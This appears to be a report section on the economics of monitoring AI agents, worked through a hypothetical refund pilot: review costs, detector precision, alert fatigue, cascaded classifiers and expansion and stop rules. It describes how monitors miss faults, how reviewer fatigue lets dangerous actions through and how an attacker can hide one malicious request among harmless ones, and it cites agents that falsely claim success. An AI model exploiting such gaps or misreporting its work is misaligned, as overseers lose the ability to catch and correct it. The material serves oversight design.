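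For the refund pilot, suppose that logging costs $1,000, a false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time and lost work, and a wrong refund does $100 of harm. Reading a run takes six minutes, which costs $4 at $40 an hour. Li reports that a strong model judge costs $0.00156 to score a text of about 600 tokens, so scoring a refund log of 3,000 tokens should cost at most five times as much. Suppose also that staff read every run after the payment, the alarm goes off at ten corrections a day, and the average number of corrections doubles once, from four to eight a day.

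| Cost | Calculation | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Assumed | $1,000 |
| Automated scoring | 6,000 × $0.0078 | $47 |
| Human review | 6,000 × $4 | $24,000 |
| False alarms | 0.24 × $2,000 | $480 |
| Extra harm before the alarm | 3.5 days × 4 cases × $100 | $1,400 |

Human review makes up almost 90% of the total cost. If staff read only 20 runs a day, review costs $2,400, but they find a tenth as many errors, so they take several times as long to detect a doubling of the error rate.

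Logging can cost much more in a large company. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every model call and reasoning step of a bank's agents would be impractically expensive. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 engineers and IT staff. It found that 57% worked in organisations where monitoring cost more than the systems it covered, and half had received an unexpected bill for monitoring data that year. These figures, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), cover monitoring of all kinds of computer systems.

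### When one more review pays

Reading one more case before the agent acts on it is worth the money if

failure rate × reviewer's chance of catching it × harm prevented > price of review

If 2% of refunds are wrong, each wrong refund does $100 of harm, and reviewers catch 85% of the wrong ones, reviewing a random refund costs $4 and prevents on average 0.02 × 0.85 × $100 = $1.70 of harm. The review would be worth its cost if a wrong refund did more than $235 of harm, or if more than 4.7% of refunds were wrong. If the shop has already sent the money and can't recover it, the review prevents no harm from that refund.

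A detector can raise the failure rate among the cases that people read. Advani reports how many false claims of success the trained text detector found when it flagged 5%, 10% and 20% of runs: 51%, 72% and 89%. Applied to 6,000 runs of which 7% are failures, these figures give the following:

| Runs, most suspicious first | Failures among them | Failure rate | Harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|
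| First 300 | 214 | 71% | $61 |
| Next 300 | 88 | 29% | $25 |
| Next 600 | 71 | 12% | $10 |
| Remaining 4,800 | 46 | 1% | $0.80 |

If each review costs $4, the shop should read the first 1,200 runs. Those reviews prevent an average of $26 of harm each, but that average doesn't justify reading the 1,201st run, because reviewing it would prevent only about 80 cents of harm.

The same reasoning supports spending more to monitor agents that can do more damage. Srikumar and Nguyen find that companies currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They recommend heavier monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings.

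Agents with similar accuracy can also have different review costs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from *READY or Not* in which two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. In the refund pilot, that difference in review rates would mean 576 more reviews, or about $2,300.

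### When one find stops many failures

A review can also prevent failures in other cases. Suppose the agent misreads one line of the refund policy and gets one refund a day wrong, with 20 days of the pilot left. A random review has a 0.5% chance of picking a wrong refund, so by the formula above it is worth 0.005 × 0.85 × $100 = $0.43. But if the shop then fixes the fault, finding the error prevents $2,000 of harm instead of $100, and the review is worth $8.50.

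If the shop plans to use the agent for a year after the pilot, the fault would cause another 365 wrong refunds, or $36,500 of harm, and a review that could prevent them all would be worth about $155. A pilot can therefore justify far more review than routine operation.

These values assume that the fault exists, that nobody else would find it and that the shop would repair it. If the shop thinks there is a 10% chance of such a fault, it should divide these values by ten, which leaves $0.85 for the pilot alone and about $16 for the following year. Staff would take about 12 days on average to find the fault if they read 20 random runs a day, or about six if they read 40, so it is better to read more in the first weeks and less later, unless the agent changes.

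The shop should also check a small random sample of the 4,800 runs that the detector ranks lowest. The detector recognises only the kinds of failure in its training data, so the sample might reveal another kind.

### Pricing two alarm thresholds

The best alarm threshold depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose the shop watches its agent for 100 days. During that time daily corrections double once, and four extra bad cases then occur each day until the alarm goes off. The false-alarm rates and delays are those calculated earlier for a chart of daily corrections. Logging and review cost the same at both thresholds, so they don't affect the comparison.

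| | Alarm at 8 corrections | Alarm at 10 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of false alarms | $10,200 | $1,600 |
| Extra bad cases before the alarm | 7.3 | 14.1 |
| Total at $100 of harm per case | $11,000 | $3,000 |
| Total at $10,000 of harm per case | $83,000 | $143,000 |

The lower threshold costs about $8,600 more in false alarms and prevents 6.8 bad cases, so it saves money overall if the average bad case causes more than about $1,300 of harm. A shop that refunds kettles should choose a threshold of ten, and a company whose agent approves large loans should probably choose eight.

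The CUSUM rule described earlier, which adds up small excesses over several days, would cost about $2,500 at $100 per case and $133,000 at $10,000 per case. Both totals are slightly lower than those for the alarm at ten, but at $10,000 per case, lowering the alarm threshold to eight would save much more than switching to CUSUM.

The result also depends on how often the agent changes. If the shop expects a doubling in only one of every ten periods of this length, the break-even harm rises to about $13,000 per case, so the higher threshold is cheaper even at $10,000.

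### Why alarms about rare failures are mostly false

When Advani's detector flagged 10% of runs, half of the flags were false alarms. Since 93% of the runs were genuine successes, it wrongly flagged 5% / 93%, or 5.4%, of them. The share of flags that are real, called precision, is

precision = (failure rate × recall) / (failure rate × recall + (1 − failure rate) × false-positive rate)

where recall is the share of failures that the detector catches, here 72%. If 7% of runs fail, precision is 50%. If 0.1% fail, it is about 1.3%, even though the detector is no worse than before.

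At a 0.1% failure rate, the refund pilot would have six failures in 6,000 runs, and the detector would flag about four of them along with 324 good runs. Checking every flag would cost about $1,300, or roughly $360 for each failure that reviewers recognised, compared with $9 at a 7% failure rate. Paying $360 is too much to prevent $100 of harm but worthwhile to prevent $10,000 of harm. Low precision alone therefore doesn't justify switching off an alarm. The calculation depends on staff reading the 300th false alarm as carefully as the first.

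### Alert fatigue

People become worse at noticing a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, according to a summary of research on human vigilance in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar decline among 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one of the commands was clearly dangerous, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

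The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. But even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own work, they would catch only about 41%. At the testers' rate, a $4 review that prevents $100 of harm when it catches an error is worth its cost only if more than 29% of cases are wrong.

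Hospitals have studied the problem for longer. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. At one hospital, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which turned out to be insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system, and the redesigned version produced 75% fewer alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tried to distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue, too much work and repeated exposure to the same alert. According to the review, the study found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them.

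A high override rate does not prove fatigue, however. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a careful doctor will override about 92% of all alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore recommends also recording why staff override alerts, how quickly they respond and what happens to the patients. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and could not show that the number of alerts caused these differences.

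The effects of monitoring patients are also mixed. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately turned alarms off.

Sending more cases to a human reviewer can let more failures through if fatigue is strong enough. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The agent proposed 125 actions, many of them dangerous. 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of proposals, and 57% got through when the reviewer saw all of them. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the best share of actions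 to review may be quite different for a real team.

An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one bad request among many harmless ones. In the same simulation, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless requests had a 40% chance of approval if the system sent most routine actions to the reviewer.

The shop can reduce fatigue by asking people to make fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve single actions, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of these rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people do read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking how approval rates change as reviewers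 tire, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. An employee whose bonus depends on the number of closed claims should not check refunds.

### The overhead of automated checks

Fatigue doesn't affect automated checks, but they use computing power and can slow the agent down. How much they do either depends mainly on how often they call a language model.

| Check | How it works | Added cost or delay |
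|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | Fixed rules test whether the files and functions in a command exist | 1.5 milliseconds per action, no tokens |
| Agent-Sentry | Fast checks, with a model judge for 3.1% of decisions | 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 if the judge sees everything |
| AgentBouncer | A model judges critical system calls, about eight per task | 38% more cost, 79% more time |
| AgentSentinel | About 64 model calls per task | 364% more cost, 356% more time |
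| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Detectors check every token and pass concerns to more expensive investigators | About 20% of the computing it monitors |

The figures for AgentBouncer and its rival AgentSentinel come from *AgentBouncer* (2026), and those for Agent-Sentry come from *Agent-Sentry* (2026). AgentBouncer's 38% amounted to only $0.0036 per programming task, about a thousandth of a $4 human review. The delay may matter more, because the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60.

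*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the 20% estimate and adds that the cost varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and says the extension takes a significant amount of compute.

Some checks save more tokens and time than they use. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that refer to files or functions that do not exist. Agents that recovered from such a mistake used a median of 22,400 tokens doing so. On 79 affected tasks, checking commands before they ran reduced token use by 11.8% and running time by 15.8%, without reducing the number of tasks solved. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be checking that an order number exists before the agent writes to the customer about it.

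For failures that take more judgment to detect, a company can have a cheap model screen everything and an expensive one examine only what the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of this method to block requests for help with dangerous weapons. The first model cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so the two together cost about 43% as much as using the second model on everything (0.33 + 0.10). Detectors that read the main model's internal activity reduced the cost much further. An earlier version of the system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The new one adds about 1%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, and flags 0.05%.

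Companies that rent a model usually can't read its internal activity, so they can use the same two stages but won't get all of the savings. The first stage also limits what the second can find. If the cheap model misses 30% of failures, those failures never reach the expensive one.

### How a dashboard can mislead

A dashboard can make monitoring look better than it is. Participants in the NIST workshops, which Rao and colleagues summarise, named Goodhart's law as one common cause. This is the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If the shop's manager promises a bonus for keeping corrections below two a day, staff can earn it by recording only half of the errors they find. The shop can reduce this risk by having someone with no stake in the target read a random sample of the same runs.

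The other cause is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Software can count tokens, seconds and failed calls for almost nothing, but finding out whether the agent wrongly refused an honest customer may require a phone call. A dashboard with nine indicators of speed and cost and one of wrong refusals can be 90% green while the agent turns honest customers away. Before choosing indicators, the shop should list the failures it fears most and mark those that no indicator covers.

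A monitor that misses a fault can also give people false confidence that nothing is wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that took seven millionths of a second per run. Its main check raised an alarm on 3.2% of runs in which researchers had corrupted a tool call and on 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption. The corrupted calls ran normally, so the monitor had nothing to detect. If a team believes there is a 10% chance of this fault and the monitor raises no alarm, its estimate should stay at 10%. The same result from a monitor that catches 90% of cases and never raises a false alarm would reduce the estimate to about 1%.

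Human checks can create the same false confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. The shop could therefore display, next to each green light, how many runs the check covered, when staff last tested it with planted failures and how many of those it caught.

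### Rules for expanding, holding and stopping

By the end of a pilot, people have spent months on the agent and may want it to succeed. If the team chooses its criteria then, it can easily find some indicator that supports expansion. It should therefore write the rules before the first run. For the refund pilot, they might look like this:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Expand | The 95% upper bound on wrong refunds is below 3%, no payment lacks an identity check, and the monitors catch at least 90 of 100 planted failures |
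| Hold | The evidence is too weak for either decision, or the model, memory or model judge has changed and the count has to start again |
| Stop | A payment exceeds $100 or lacks an identity check, or nobody can show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false |

The number of refunds checked matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 2%. If staff check 1,000 refunds and find every error, the agent meets the 3% limit only with 20 errors or fewer, so it has a 56% chance of passing. If they check all 6,000, it is almost certain to pass. The shop should do this calculation first, or it may reject a good agent because the test was too small.

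*READY or Not* uses a stricter procedure. The team chooses its rules for human review on one set of cases, freezes them and tests them on 375 others. The system qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reaches the target. This result depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. In 311 of 496 policies, every case then went to a person, so the system qualified without handling any case on its own. The shop's rule for expansion should therefore also limit the share of cases that staff must review.

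Rules can also move an agent back to closer supervision automatically. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Work can continue on a smaller scale during a hold. In August 2026, OpenAI postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and ran smaller ones first to gather more evidence about the model's behaviour.

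Because no list of rules will cover every failure, staff should be able to stop the agent for a reason that nobody wrote down, but its use should expand only if it meets every written condition. The shop also has to name the person who makes these decisions. In Splunk's survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not settled which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent.

### Limiting actions that cannot be undone

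A faster alarm helps only if it comes in time to prevent the harm. If money paid to an impostor is gone within an hour, an alarm that takes 3.5 days comes too late to recover it. The shop then has to limit in advance what the agent can do.

The shop could hold every payment for three days. If the agent's error rate doubles and the alarm threshold is eight corrections a day, the alarm has a 91% chance of going off within three days, so the shop will usually learn of the change before any of the extra wrong payments go out. Honest customers would also wait three days for their money, but the shop could apply the delay only to new accounts or to refunds above $50.

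Another way to limit losses is to cap the total refunded each day. A badly broken agent that issues 200 refunds a day of up to $100 each could pay out $70,000 in 3.5 days. If normal refunds average $40 each, they total $8,000 a day, so a daily cap of $10,000 would rarely affect customers and would halve the maximum loss to $35,000.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue against relying on such limits instead of monitoring, because limits work only against failures that someone has predicted. This is true of many rules, but a limit on irreversible actions needs less foresight, since the shop has to know which actions it cannot undo but not why the agent might take them. Monitoring is still needed to catch harm that builds up from small, permitted actions, such as thousands of slightly generous refunds.

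### Harm that nobody can price

Some people will object to using a cost model when a failure can kill a patient, expose someone's medical records or destroy public trust. No sum makes up for such losses, and a company that invents one may use it to justify spending less on safety.

The usual reply is that choosing a threshold already puts a price on harm, even if no one writes it down. Under the assumptions above, a team that sets the alarm at ten corrections instead of eight values the harm from a bad case at less than about $1,300. Stating that figure lets others challenge it. Turan's simulation weights approving a catastrophic action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change which policy ranks best. Often a team doesn't need an exact price, only to decide whether the harm is above or below the break-even point.

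This reply works well for refunds but less well for rare disasters. Suppose a failure would cost $10 million and none has occurred in 6,000 cases. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.05%, which allows an expected loss anywhere from near zero to $5,000 per case. That range is too wide for the model to be useful. The calculation also obscures the fact that the shop saves money by reviewing fewer cases, while the customers it wrongly refuses bear much of the harm.

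In such cases, a team can set a limit on harm first and then look for the cheapest monitoring that meets it. For example, a hospital could bar an agent from changing a dose without a doctor's approval, and use the cost model only to decide how to check the agent's appointment reminders. If no affordable monitoring can meet the limit, the agent should not do that task.
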